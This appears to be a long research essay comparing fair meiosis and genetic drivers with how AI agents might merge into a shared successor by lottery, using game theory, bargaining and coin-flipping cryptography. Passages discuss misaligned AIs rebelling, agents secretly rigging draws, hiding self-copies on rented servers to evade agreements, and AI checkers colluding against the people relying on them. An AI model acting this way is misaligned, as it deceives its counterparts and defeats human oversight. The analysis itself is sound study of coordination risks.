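We don't know which of these attitudes AI agents will have. The LessWrong post *All About Concave and Convex Agents* observes that shared plans are easier to make with "concave" agents, which value each extra unit of resources less than the last. It suggests that most agents will be concave because they take their best opportunities first, but that training could produce convex ones if it rewarded late, small improvements more heavily. A commenter imagined a trade between two agents whose utility doubles with every extra unit. They would toss a coin weighted by their relative power, and the loser would give everything to the winner.

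Developers might choose an AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value extra resources less the more they have, so that people could pay a misaligned AI a small amount not to rebel. An AI that valued resources linearly and had a 50 percent chance of seizing the universe would demand more than half the universe to hold back. The paper's main example is an AI whose utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). Starting from nothing, this AI would prefer a certain $70 to an even chance of unlimited wealth. Two such AIs would split shared resources rather than flip a coin for all of them.

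Current models don't all lean that way. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. For OpenAI's full-size models, the sure amount worth as much as the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and very often refused. The study didn't separate dislike of risk from declining interest in extra tokens. A gamble for 20 tokens is also weak evidence of how a model would treat a gamble for everything it has. But if the trend towards risk neutrality held, agents would see little difference between a draw and a split unless the prize was hard to divide.

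### Copies can be counted across genes

An even draw treats two alleles equally because a win is worth the same to each, namely one copy in a gamete. Okasha calls fitness "trivially (fully) comparable across genes". His version of Harsanyi's argument therefore avoids an objection from the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark. They pointed out that Harsanyi had to compare one person's utility with another's, although the standard theory derives each person's utility from that person's preferences alone.

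Those preferences don't determine a unit of utility. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, never changes what the agent would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that we can't assume a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob, any more than we can equate a grade of A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving.

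A weighted-sum merger has this problem as soon as someone asks for equal weights. Suppose a successor can choose among three plans, and we multiply the thumbtack maker's utilities by 10.

| Plan | Paperclip maker | Thumbtack maker | Equal-weight sum | Sum after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paperclips | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All thumbtacks | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mixed plan | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

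The successor now makes only thumbtacks instead of following the mixed plan, although neither agent's preferences have changed. Bargainers could cancel this effect by cutting the thumbtack maker's weight to a tenth of the paperclip maker's, so it doesn't prevent them from agreeing on a plan. But "equal weights" has no fixed meaning until they agree on a unit. If the thumbtack maker announces that success is worth 4 to it instead of 1, it may not be lying, because if utility only represents preferences, the claim is neither true nor false without a shared unit.

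An even draw between paperclips and thumbtacks needs no common unit of value, since each agent has a one-half chance of winning on any scale. Other methods share this advantage. In Nash bargaining, multiplying one agent's utilities by 10 multiplies every product of gains by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. If both agents get zero without a deal, the mixed plan scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the even draw scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and both agents prefer the mixed plan. Wanting to avoid comparing utilities is therefore not enough to justify a lottery.

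An even draw also gives the agents equal chances but not equal gains. Suppose each assigns 0 to a war that destroys everything and 1 to complete success. The paperclip maker likes thumbtacks almost as much as paperclips, and gives a thumbtack universe 0.9. The thumbtack maker gives a paperclip universe 0. Winning rather than losing the draw then raises the paperclip maker from 0.9 to 1 and the thumbtack maker from 0 to 1. Anyone who thought the two scales were comparable would be tempted to let the thumbtack maker win outright, but an even draw keeps their chances equal despite this difference. Alleles don't differ in this way, because neither allele gets any copies from a gamete that carries the other.

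### Resources that serve only one goal

Two agents can agree on how to improve a successor without a common scale of value, as long as the same changes make it better by each agent's own standards. Additional gametes benefit both of two rival alleles, since each gamete could carry either one. For AI agents, energy and computing power come close to being such a shared benefit, because they are useful for most goals.

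Other resources are useful for only one goal. Say the successor will control 10 units of general resources, and a fair coin will decide its goal. The agents can exchange 2 of those units for equipment that is worth 5 units to a successor that makes paperclips and nothing to one that makes thumbtacks. They can get similar equipment for thumbtacks, also for 2 units.

| What the agents do | Paperclip maker expects | Thumbtack maker expects |
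|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10 units | 5 | 5 |
| Buy paperclip equipment before the draw | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 8 = 4 |
| Buy both kinds before the draw | ½ × 11 = 5.5 | ½ × 11 = 5.5 |
| Draw first, then let the winner buy its own kind | ½ × 13 = 6.5 | ½ × 13 = 6.5 |

If only paperclip equipment is on offer, the agents disagree about buying it even though neither can alter the odds. The paperclip maker has a reason to steer the merger towards assets that will be useless if it loses. The nearest genetic equivalent is an allele that helps only the sperm that carry it. Even if meiosis were fair, the allele would be in more than half of the successful gametes, which would make it a driver. Okasha's alignment result requires even odds among the gametes that succeed, which is a stricter condition than fair meiosis alone.

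Holding the draw first removes the quarrel over equipment, but it also weakens the incentive to contribute. Before the draw, both agents want the successor to be rich. Once the draw is over, a loser that cares only about its own goal has no reason to share a technical secret or hand over a hidden reserve. An allele that misses one gamete, by contrast, can still gain from the organism's later gametes.

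## The shared body as the reason cheating genes are suppressed

An allele that misses one gamete still depends on the body it shares with the allele that got in, because every gene in the cell nucleus can reach the next generation only through that body's eggs or sperm. A driver that damages the body therefore harms nearly all of them. Parties have a shared fate when they can gain only if something they all depend on succeeds. The driver is a partial exception because it can also gain by taking a larger share, but it too leaves no copies if the body has no offspring.

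If cheating genes are suppressed because genes depend on a common body, we can learn little from the success of fair meiosis about AI agents that have not yet merged.

### When suppression pays

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled the conflict between a cheating gene and the rest of the genome. They studied trait distorters, which are genes that gain extra copies by changing a trait of the organism in a way that reduces its number of offspring. For example, some genes on the X chromosome kill sperm that carry a Y. A male with such a gene has mostly daughters, who inherit it, but he also has less sperm, and his other genes end up mostly in the more common sex.

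Suppose a distorter reaches a fraction (1 + t)/2 of the offspring of a parent with one copy, and the parent loses a fraction c of its offspring as a result. The distorter spreads when

c < t(1 − c).

For a three-quarters share (t = 0.5), this gives a limit of a one-third loss, the same as in the earlier example of a driver.

Suppression also has a cost, s, such as the energy a cell spends on silencing the distorter. Once every organism carries the distorter, a suppressor on another chromosome spreads when

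s < c.

A suppressor that reduces an organism's offspring by 1 percent does very well against a distorter that reduces them by 20 percent, because the suppressor's carriers leave 99 offspring for every 80 that other organisms leave. The same suppressor would fail against a distorter that reduced offspring by only half a percent. Selection therefore removes only the stronger distorters. After the suppressor spreads, the distorter gains no extra copies, but suppressing it still reduces its carriers' offspring, so it dies out.

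This suppressor has a much larger advantage than the one in Veller's model, because it prevents damage to the organism it is in. Scott and West also expect suppression to reduce the organism's fitness only slightly. One suppressor in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* destroys the RNA copies of a distorter, probably with a negligible effect on the fly's fitness. Selection also tends to strengthen an unsuppressed distorter, which can increase its harm until selection favors suppressing it.

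Scott and West then estimated how much distortion an organism would suffer over long periods, with new distorters and suppressors continually arising. If a fraction θ of the genome gains from a distortion of strength k, and distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is roughly

kθ/(1 − θ).

In women, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus would all gain from a bias towards daughters. They make up about 4 percent of the genes, so the average distortion would be about 4 percent of k. If half the genome gained, the formula would give k itself, as though nothing suppressed the distorters. Two merging agents of equal size would be in that position, because there would be no uninvolved majority.

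The same reasoning would apply to agents that already depended on one successor. Each would have reason to prevent tampering if it would lose less by preventing it than by suffering the damage. Before they merge, however, the agents have separate resources, so one loses nothing when tampering damages its rival's.

The evidence from sex-ratio distorters fits the model fairly well. In most species with a driver on the X chromosome, biologists have found suppressors on both the Y and the non-sex chromosomes. But Scott and West set aside one of the best-studied drivers, the Segregation Distorter of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which gains by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly. Any harm it does to the fly as a whole reduces its own success along with that of every other gene, so selection on the driver itself favours reducing the harm.

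### A survey of one driver

Segregation Distorter, or SD, kills sperm that carry a long stretch of repeated DNA called Responder. A male with one SD chromosome and one sensitive chromosome may pass SD to all his offspring. Yet SD makes up less than 10 percent of the relevant chromosomes in every population biologists have sampled.

In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) studied 90 inbred fly strains from North Carolina to find out what limits the spread of Segregation Distorter (SD). Only two strains seemed to have too few repeats of Responder, SD's target, for SD to work, so loss of the target did not seem to be the main reason.

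The researchers crossed each strain with flies that carried a strong SD chromosome from Wisconsin. They made each cross in both directions because a son gets his X chromosome from his mother. Sons of North Carolina mothers therefore received any suppressors on that strain's X, while sons of mothers from the SD stock received an X without suppressors. The researchers then mated the sons and measured the share of their offspring that inherited SD. That share would be 50 percent under fair meiosis and 100 percent under full drive, and they took anything below 90 percent as a sign of suppression.

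The paper's abstract and its results section give different counts.

| What the count covers | Strains |
|---|---|
| Abstract: strains with suppressors on the X or on chromosomes unrelated to sex | 52 of 90 |
| Results: strains that weakened drive when sons had the strain's own X | 74 of 88 (84%) |
| Results: strains that weakened drive without help from their X | 51 of 88 (58%) |
| Results: strains with evidence of a suppressor on the X | 46 of 88 (52%) |

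The results section leaves out the two strains with an insensitive target. Its count of 51 may also include strains whose target is only less sensitive than usual. More than half the strains resisted SD by either the abstract's count or the broadest count in the results.

Chang and colleagues also found that, among males with SD, those with one strong suppressor on the X fathered an average of 225 offspring, while those without it fathered 104. The suppressor apparently saved sperm that SD would have killed. The shared-body explanation requires a benefit of that size to the whole organism.

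SD itself may also have benefited from the suppressor. A typical male with the suppressor passed SD to about 55 percent of his offspring, or roughly 124, while a male without it passed SD to nearly all of his 104. By this rough calculation, killing rival sperm left SD with fewer copies, but it cut the rival chromosome's copies from about 101 to almost none. Each male had two females to himself in the laboratory, so the numbers may differ in the wild, where males compete.

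The survey doesn't show that SD caused the suppressors to spread. Some populations without SD, including one in Texas, also have many suppressors. Changes to many different genes can weaken SD, so some suppressors may have become common for other reasons. Chang and colleagues attribute the rarity of SD in the United States to both suppressors and the harm SD chromosomes do to flies.

They also tested only one version of SD. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared it with another version that has the same main driver gene in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*. When they made flies produce more RNA from Responder, drive by the Wisconsin version weakened, but drive by the other version did not. A suppressor that stops one version may therefore fail against the other, which could help explain why the North Carolina flies have several suppressors.

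### Cheating that costs the body little

Female meiosis is a useful test of the explanation because a driver can send the competing allele to a polar body without destroying any gametes. If the driver does no other harm, c is close to zero. Genes on other chromosomes then lose almost nothing, so selection would not favor even a slightly harmful suppressor.

Drive in female meiosis seems to have been common. Chromosomes compete through their centromeres, the regions where the cell's machinery attaches to pull chromosomes apart. In mice, larger centromeres bind more of the attachment proteins and tend to turn towards the side of the cell that will become the egg. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, a 2026 review by Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, argues that such competition helps explain why centromeres evolve so quickly even though their function stays the same. This competition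 may also have changed the number of chromosomes. In humans and chickens, a chromosome formed by joining two others is more likely than its unjoined counterparts to enter the egg, while in some laboratory mice it is less likely to.

Other drivers in female meiosis do harm the body that carries them, and that harm limits their spread. In maize, a variant of chromosome 10 called Ab10 passes to 70 to 83 percent of the offspring of plants with one copy. Plants with two copies produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. Only about 6 percent of maize lines carry Ab10.

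A shared fate gives parties a reason to stop cheating that wastes resources, but it does not make them care who wins. Among AI agents, the closest parallel to a cheating gene is an agent that secretly weights the coin. If the paperclip maker raises its odds from 50 to 70 percent without using up any resources, the successor still has all 10 units, so an outsider that cares only about the successor's wealth has no reason to object. The thumbtack maker loses 2 units in expectation and has to discover the cheating itself.

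### Costly cheating that spreads anyway

The *wtf* genes of the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* are harder to reconcile with the shared-body explanation, because they waste many of the yeast's spores, its equivalent of gametes. *Veni, vidi, vici* (López Hernández and Zanders, 2018) describes how they do this. When a yeast cell with one copy of a *wtf* driver undergoes meiosis, it makes a poison that enters all four of its spores. The two spores that inherit the driver also make an antidote, and most of the others die.

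The driver is in two living spores, as it would have been after a fair meiosis, and becomes more common only because its rival loses copies. Genes on other chromosomes lose about half of their copies, so by Scott and West's reasoning they should benefit greatly from suppression. Yet Presgraves and colleagues report that *wtf* drivers have existed in this group of yeasts for more than 100 million years. The standard laboratory strain has 25 *wtf* genes and another strain has 32, although many no longer drive.

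Drivers may succeed partly because the damage disappears once a driver has spread through a population. When both parents carry it, every spore makes the antidote and survives. The damage returns when strains with different drivers mate. Often fewer than half of their offspring are viable, even when the strains' DNA is more than 99.5 percent identical. If each parent contributes a different driver at the same place on a chromosome, a normal spore gets only one antidote and dies from the other driver's poison. In one such cross, 77 percent of the surviving spores had an extra copy of chromosome 3, where most *wtf* genes are. López Hernández and Zanders suggest that these spores survived because they had antidotes from both parents.

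The yeast does have suppressors. Some *wtf* genes make only an antidote, and probably descend from drivers that lost the ability to make poison. They protect the spores that inherit them, but don't stop the driver from making poison. They help the rest of the genome only as a side effect of preserving themselves.

This weakens the claim that a shared body is enough to prevent harmful cheating. Nearly all the genes would gain if no spores died, but an effective suppressor may still not arise, or may arise only after the driver has spread.

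### Drivers that persist

Suppressors can appear quickly. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, describe the Paris driver of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, which spread from southeast Africa over about two decades and is still spreading today. Wherever it arrived, it quickly became common and populations became mostly female. Suppressors followed within years and restored the normal sex ratio.

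The same paper contrasts Paris with a driver called SR in a North American fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. SR is more than a million years old. Males that carry it have only daughters, and in laboratory experiments it has driven populations to extinction. In the wild, about 30 percent of X chromosomes near the US-Mexico border carry it, and it becomes rarer further north until it disappears in Canada. This pattern has been stable for at least 80 years. Large studies from the 1940s to the 2010s found no suppressor.

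Price and colleagues consider several explanations for why no suppressor of SR has been found. The researchers looked hardest where SR was common, which makes it less likely that they missed one. SR's effects on the sex ratio make it unlikely that SR does too little harm for selection to favor suppression. An isolated subspecies has completely suppressed another driver, which suggests that the species is not bad at evolving suppressors. Chance is also an unsatisfying explanation after a million years.

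Price and colleagues suggest that SR won a long arms race against its suppressors. Rearrangements of its chromosome have locked more than 2,100 genes together, which would have allowed SR to accumulate defences against earlier suppressors. A new suppressor might have to overcome all of them at once. But they note that if those earlier suppressors have disappeared, the defences against them no longer do anything, and it is unclear why SR has kept them.

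A suppressor may also fail because it helps the body without helping itself. In *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, Madgwick and Wolf (2021) examined how this could depend on when a driver kills, assuming that a suppressor works only on a driver in the same cell. If the driver makes its poison before meiosis, the suppressor is in the same cell and can block the poison, saving the gametes.

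A suppressor can't save a copy of itself if the poison appears after the first division of meiosis, when the driver and its rival are in separate cells. A suppressor in the driver's cell blocks the poison, but this saves the rival's cell, which lacks the suppressor. A suppressor in the rival's cell can't reach the driver, and it dies with the rival. Madgwick and Wolf therefore predict that drivers that kill at this stage will last longest, though they acknowledge that current evidence can't show whether ancient drivers do so.

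The *t*-haplotype, a driver in house mice, may be a counterexample. It is more than 2 million years old and has no confirmed suppressor, but Presgraves and colleagues report that its driving genes are active before meiosis. A male with one copy passes it to 90 to 100 percent of his offspring. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, which keeps the driver from taking over. The share of mice that carry it ranges from zero to about 30 percent, depending on the population.

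The shared body therefore restrains the mouse driver even without a suppressor. As the driver becomes common, more mice inherit two copies, so it destroys more of the bodies it depends on. But this check takes many generations to work, so it would not restrain an agent that rigged a single draw.

Madgwick and Wolf's argument is also relevant to agents. Even if several agents depended on one successor, each might prefer to leave the work of keeping the draw fair to another. Suppose ten agents would each lose 1 unit if someone rigged the draw, and any one of them could prevent it by giving up 3 units. Prevention would save the group 10 units, but an agent that acted alone would give up 3 units to save only 1 of its own.

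### How much drive has shaped genomes

Biologists disagree more about how much drive has mattered than about whether it exists. Presgraves and colleagues argue that repeated episodes of drive explain many genome features with no obvious benefit to the organism, including large blocks of repeated DNA and some chromosome rearrangements. They also think drive has contributed to the rapid evolution of genes involved in making sperm and separating chromosomes. They call their broader conclusion, that drive is an important and underappreciated force in genome evolution, a "hunch".

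Drive is easy to miss. In fruit flies, biologists have identified more than 20 independent drivers on sex chromosomes but only one on the other chromosomes, partly because a skewed sex ratio is easy to see. A successful suppressor also hides the driver it suppresses, but crosses between populations or species can reveal the driver by separating the two.

The evidence is thinner in humans. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe a recent systematic review in which most reports of biased inheritance were preliminary or conflicting. They consider it an open question whether true drive exists in humans.

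An extensive history of drive would be compatible with Scott and West's model. They argue that cheating genes have little lasting effect on organisms' traits, whereas Presgraves and colleagues focus mostly on the contents and structure of genomes. A genome full of old drivers and suppressors can still produce a healthy organism.

Keeping cheating genes suppressed can burden a species. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a driver called Stellate on its X chromosome and a suppressor on its Y. Males with both or neither are fertile, but males with Stellate and no suppressor are sterile, so the fly now depends on a defence it would not need if the driver had never evolved.

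If Presgraves and colleagues are right, genes have repeatedly broken the rule of fair meiosis and selection has repeatedly restored it. Fair meiosis is therefore a better precedent for agents that will have many chances to detect and repair cheating than for agents that will hold a single, irreversible lottery.

### Partners that reproduce together

Fair meiosis combines a shared body with a lottery, but some organisms have aligned interests without a lottery between them. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* gives several examples. Mitochondria have their own genes and pass to the next generation inside the host's eggs. Cockroaches pass on bacteria through their ovaries, and some fungi live inside grasses and disperse with them. In each case, the partners reproduce together, so each benefits from the other's success even though they are unrelated.

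The partners' interests align because neither can leave descendants except through the body they share. Living in the same body would not be enough, since a parasite that can move to a new host may gain by damaging the old one.

When partners share only some routes into the next generation, they have only some interests in common. Animals usually inherit mitochondria from their mothers, so a son's mitochondria are usually not passed on. A mitochondrial gene would gain if its host had more daughters, even at the expense of sons, while most genes in the nucleus would lose. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that infects many insects and also passes through mothers, exploits this difference. As Larracuente and colleagues explain, when an infected male mates with an incompatible female, the embryos fail to develop. The male could not have passed on his *Wolbachia* anyway, and the loss of those embryos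 reduces competition for the offspring of infected females.

AI agents could share a fate in this way without sharing a body if each could achieve its goals only through the same successor. An agent that kept a hidden copy of itself or a private reserve would be more like *Wolbachia* in a male, because it could gain elsewhere from the successor's failure. A merger by lottery preserves only one agent's goals, but a host and its mitochondria both continue into the next generation, so they are a closer precedent for a successor that serves both agents' goals.

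### Mongooses that cannot identify their pups

Banded mongooses have separate bodies and can breed again independently, but they share an interest in one litter because they don't know which pups are their own. The females in a group, about five on average, give birth in the same den on the same morning and nurse the pups without apparent favouritism. After about a month, individual adults begin to feed and protect individual pups, and they continue until the pups are about three months old.

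*A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* describes an experiment that made mothers and pups less equal. Over 34 breeding attempts in seven wild groups, researchers gave half the pregnant females in each group 50 grams of cooked egg a day and gave the others none. In total, 101 mothers received the egg and 97 did not. The fed mothers gained more weight, and their pups weighed an estimated 165 grams at birth, compared with 142 grams for the other pups.

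The fed mothers then gave more care to the unfed mothers' pups than to their own. Unfed mothers showed no preference. The smaller pups caught up because they received more food. At two to three months, they weighed 421 grams on average, compared with 414 for the fed mothers' pups.

Suppose extra care would raise a small pup's chance of survival by 20 percentage points and a large pup's by 10. If a mother thinks each pup is equally likely to be hers, helping the small one raises her own offspring's expected chance of survival by 10 points, and helping the large one raises it by only 5. If she knew the large pup was hers, helping the small one would gain her nothing.

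The mothers were related, which could have given them another reason to help. But in the researchers' model, a mother who knew which pup was hers would swap it for a needier one only if relatedness between the mothers was above about 0.7. Relatedness in these groups is typically 0.24, roughly the same as between half-siblings.

Even in the model, ignorance did not remove every conflict. When two mothers are in similar condition, both do better by raising the larger pup. They agree that the stronger mother should take the smaller pup only when providing care is much less of a burden for her. This matches ordinary litters, where mothers differ less and larger pups get more care. So a veil of ignorance doesn't always produce equal treatment, and the experiment may have worked because it made the mothers so unequal.

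The common interest also disappears when mothers can tell whose pups are whose. If some females give birth on different days, or researchers use contraceptives to stop older females from breeding, females kill other females' pups. Each female has her own body and can have more young later, so the death of another mother's pups need not harm her.

Before the draw, AI agents without a common body are like mongoose mothers with a communal litter, because either agent may turn out to have a stake in the successor. Unlike a mongoose mother, who may never learn which pup is hers, the agents soon learn who won. A loser that still has its own resources could then do better by attacking the successor than by leaving it alone.

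## What could replace a shared body among AI agents

The best argument that designed agents need no biological precedent starts from the fact that a losing agent with no resources left can't attack the successor. Alleles share a fate because evolution put them in one body, but two agents could create a shared fate by inspecting each other, building a successor together and giving it everything they own. Dai saw merging as a way to avoid some of the costs of trade, such as enforcing contracts. A LessWrong commenter defending the same scheme said the aim was to eliminate "courts, not bargaining".

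In the LessWrong discussion of low-cost coordination, Dai described what can happen when nothing enforces an agreement. In the example, country A has a 90 percent chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and giving A the victory on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from going to war anyway. B then survives only if it wins both the roll and the war, so its chance of survival falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. B could instead surrender in return for compensation, but A could take the compensation back once it was in charge.

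To avoid this, agents that merge by lottery have to hand over their resources before the draw, make sure neither can rig it, and give the loser no reason to resist afterwards.

### Handing everything over

The agents have to transfer their resources before the draw because the loser has no reason to do so afterward. But neither wants to go first. If the paperclip maker gives its factories to the successor, the thumbtack maker may keep its own and take over the paperclip maker, which can no longer defend itself. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both hand over their resources and 1 if neither does. If only one hands them over, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each agent then does better by keeping its resources, whatever the other does, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

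Agents without a shared body may still be able to cooperate if they can read each other's programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both agents submit it, both hand over their resources and each gets 3. An agent that changed its program to hold back would get only 1, because the other program would hold back too.

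CliqueBot also rejects a partner that would cooperate but whose code differs from its own by a single character. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is more flexible because it searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot find this proof and cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues have since put this theory into a form that a computer can check.

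Two merging agents could use such programs to make each transfer conditional on the other, so that neither has to trust the other to follow. They may not need full information about each other. In experiments where programs had only partial information, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency supported more cooperation. They regard this as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might cooperate against the people relying on them.

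Humans have also used joint successors to avoid conflict. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion pointed out that noble families often arranged marriages for this purpose. But parents usually hand their resources to their children as late as possible, whereas merging AIs would hand over theirs immediately.

### The loser's choice

Of 100 units of resources, suppose the loser has kept k and the successor has the rest. A fight would destroy half of everything, and each side would win with a probability equal to its share of the holdings. The loser would have k chances in 100 of winning the remaining 50 units, so a fight is worth

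(k/100) × 50 = k/2.

If the deal requires the loser to give up its reserve for nothing, the loser does better by fighting than by complying for any k above zero. Even a reserve of 2 units gives it a 2 percent chance of winning 50, while complying would leave it with nothing. The fight would cut the successor's expected holdings from 98 units to 49.

| Loser's reserve | What the loser expects from a fight | What the successor expects from a fight | What the successor has if it pays the loser k/2 to surrender the reserve |
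|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49 | 99 |
| 20 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |

The agents can remove the loser's reason to fight by making the handover complete, so that k is zero, or by promising the loser a consolation share of at least k/2, which would take much less from the successor than a fight. But a successor that serves only the winner's goal has no reason to hand over that share once the loser has surrendered its reserve, just as country A had no reason to honour its promise of compensation. The agents would have to build the share into the successor's goals, or let the loser keep half its reserve.

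A share of k/2 is also too small if the loser can hide its reserve of k units. A losing thumbtack maker could secretly turn all k units into thumbtacks and get a value of k without fighting.

A consolation share may be useless to the agents with the most reason to hold a lottery. In Dai's example, each AI needs 60 percent of the universe. If a fight left only 50 of the 100 units, neither AI could succeed, so the loser of the lottery would have no reason to start one. But if a fight left 70, a loser with 2 units would have a 2 percent chance of success by fighting and none by complying. Any share below 60 would be worthless to it, and a share of 60 would make the winner fail. These agents need a complete handover that leaves the loser with nothing to fight with, which is the position of genes in the cell nucleus from the start.

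### Tossing a coin at a distance

The agents also need a draw that neither can rig. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, posed the problem for Alice and Bob, a divorced couple in different cities who want to decide who gets the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice announce that the coin came up tails. The basic solution uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse:

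1. Alice secretly picks a whole number, applies the function to it, and sends Bob the result.
2. Bob guesses whether her number is even or odd.
3. Alice reveals the number. If Bob guessed right, he wins.
4. Bob applies the function to the number and checks that he gets the result she sent him.

Bob can't work out the number from the result. Alice can't change her number after hearing his guess, because no other number gives the same result.

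A function that hides even whether a number is odd might not exist, so Blum gave a second version that relies on large numbers being hard to factor into primes. Bob multiplies two secret primes to get a number n. Alice picks a number x and sends Bob the remainder when x² is divided by n. If n were 21, both 2 and 5 would give a remainder of 4. These two numbers are of different types, which anyone can tell apart with a quick calculation. Bob guesses the type of Alice's number. He can do no better than chance, however much computing power he has, because the remainder fits both types equally well.

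To cheat, Alice would have to know a number of each type. But the difference between two such numbers shares a factor with n, as 5 − 2 = 3 does with 21, so finding both would amount to factoring n. Bob could try to cheat by choosing an unsuitable n, so Alice tests n with 80 random challenges. An n that let him cheat would pass them all with a probability of only 1 in 2⁸⁰.

Blum recommended a 160-digit n. Computers can now factor numbers of that size, so AI agents would need larger ones. One of the agents might also know a faster way to factor, which would let it choose the result in Alice's role but give it no advantage in Bob's.

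The same method works for unequal odds. Alice and Bob can toss 80 coins in one exchange and read the results as a binary number. For a 60-40 draw, the paperclip maker would win if the number fell in the lowest 60 percent of the range.

### When one side stops answering

Alice learns the result before Bob does. If she doesn't like it, she can stop answering and claim that his guess never arrived. Blum solved this by having both sides sign their messages, so that a judge could force them to finish.

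*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved that two parties can't fully solve this problem by exchanging messages. Cleve considered the result each party would announce if the other quit at a given point. Before any messages are sent, the two results are independent, so if both are fair they match only half the time. By the end of an honest toss they always match. The chance of a match must therefore rise at some point during the exchange, and a cheat can exploit this by checking its own provisional result before deciding whether to quit.

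In a toss with r rounds of messages, at least one party can shift the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2). That is about 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.01 percentage points for 1,000. Cleve also described a protocol that makes many small tosses and takes the majority result, so that a party who quits spoils only one of them. The possible bias is then proportional to 1/√r, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best known protocols did no better for more than two decades.

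The limit set by Cleve's theorem matters less when two rivals want opposite results, because they can agree that whoever stops answering loses the draw. An agent that quits can still bias the result, as the theorem requires, but only in its rival's favour. But each may accuse the other of going silent first, and someone has to decide who is right.

If the agents have already handed their resources to a machine that both have inspected, the machine can receive the messages and apply the rule. It could also make the toss itself, as in Slepnev's version of the merger, by combining a bit from each agent. If the agents commit to their bits before revealing them, the result is fair as long as at least one bit is random. Handing over everything therefore makes an honest draw easier and leaves the loser without the means to fight.

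A larger group can manage without such a machine if most of its members are honest. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that a group can jointly compute any function of its members' private inputs as long as fewer than half of the members are malicious. For a coin toss, the function would combine a random bit from each member. Each member can split its bit among the group in pieces that reveal nothing until a majority combines them. In a group of five, any three can recover a missing bit, so two cheaters can't read the others' bits early or spoil the toss by quitting. Two agents can't use this method on their own, because if one cheats, the honest agent is only half of the group.

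An honest majority resembles the uninvolved genes that suppress drivers, but unlike those genes, its members may gain by cheating together. In an even draw among ten agents, six could rig the draw so that the winner was always one of the six, raising each one's chance from 10 to about 17 percent. The honest majority would be more secure if it included parties with no goal in the draw but something to lose from a war, or if the agents had an outside supervisor like the one in the 2010 proposal.

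### Hidden copies and unreadable values

These methods work only if the agents can find everything each of them controls. A commenter in the discussion of low-cost coordination argued that people are easier to punish because they have bodies, which are hard to hide from a government. An AI that can copy itself anywhere in the world might find it easy to break an agreement and disappear.

In the loser's choice, a hidden copy is a reserve that the other agent has failed to find. The thumbtack maker could transfer every factory it owns and still leave a copy of itself running on a rented server. If the copy had access to any resources, it would have a reason to work against the successor. A proof that the original program will surrender everything it controls wouldn't cover the copy, so the agents would also have to search each other's computers, finances and contacts, and they couldn't be certain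 they had found everything.

The agents may also be unable to read each other's values. The same commenter doubted that advanced AIs will have explicit utility functions, because a neural network's goals might be spread throughout the network and hard to write down. The post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. It argues that coordinating this way would require much better interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

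Dai replied that AIs wouldn't have to write down their utility functions. They might isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai conceded that they would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights. Some AIs' values might be too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. Dai expected those AIs to lose out to others that are nearly as intelligent but can merge because their values are separable.

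Dai also argued more generally that AI developers, or competition among AIs, can explore a much wider range of possible minds than biological evolution could. Some of those minds should be much better than humans at coordinating, and this advantage should help them spread. One critic objected that cooperative organisms don't always do better, because genes are selfish and some organisms take the benefits of cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that the argument was about cooperation that comes with some way to make sure it is mutual.

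But such a mechanism won't necessarily appear just because it would be useful. The *wtf* drivers have persisted in yeast even though nearly all of its other genes would gain from stopping them. Unlike evolution, AI developers can aim for a solution, so the comparison doesn't refute Dai. It does suggest that competition alone might take a long time to produce agents that can merge safely.

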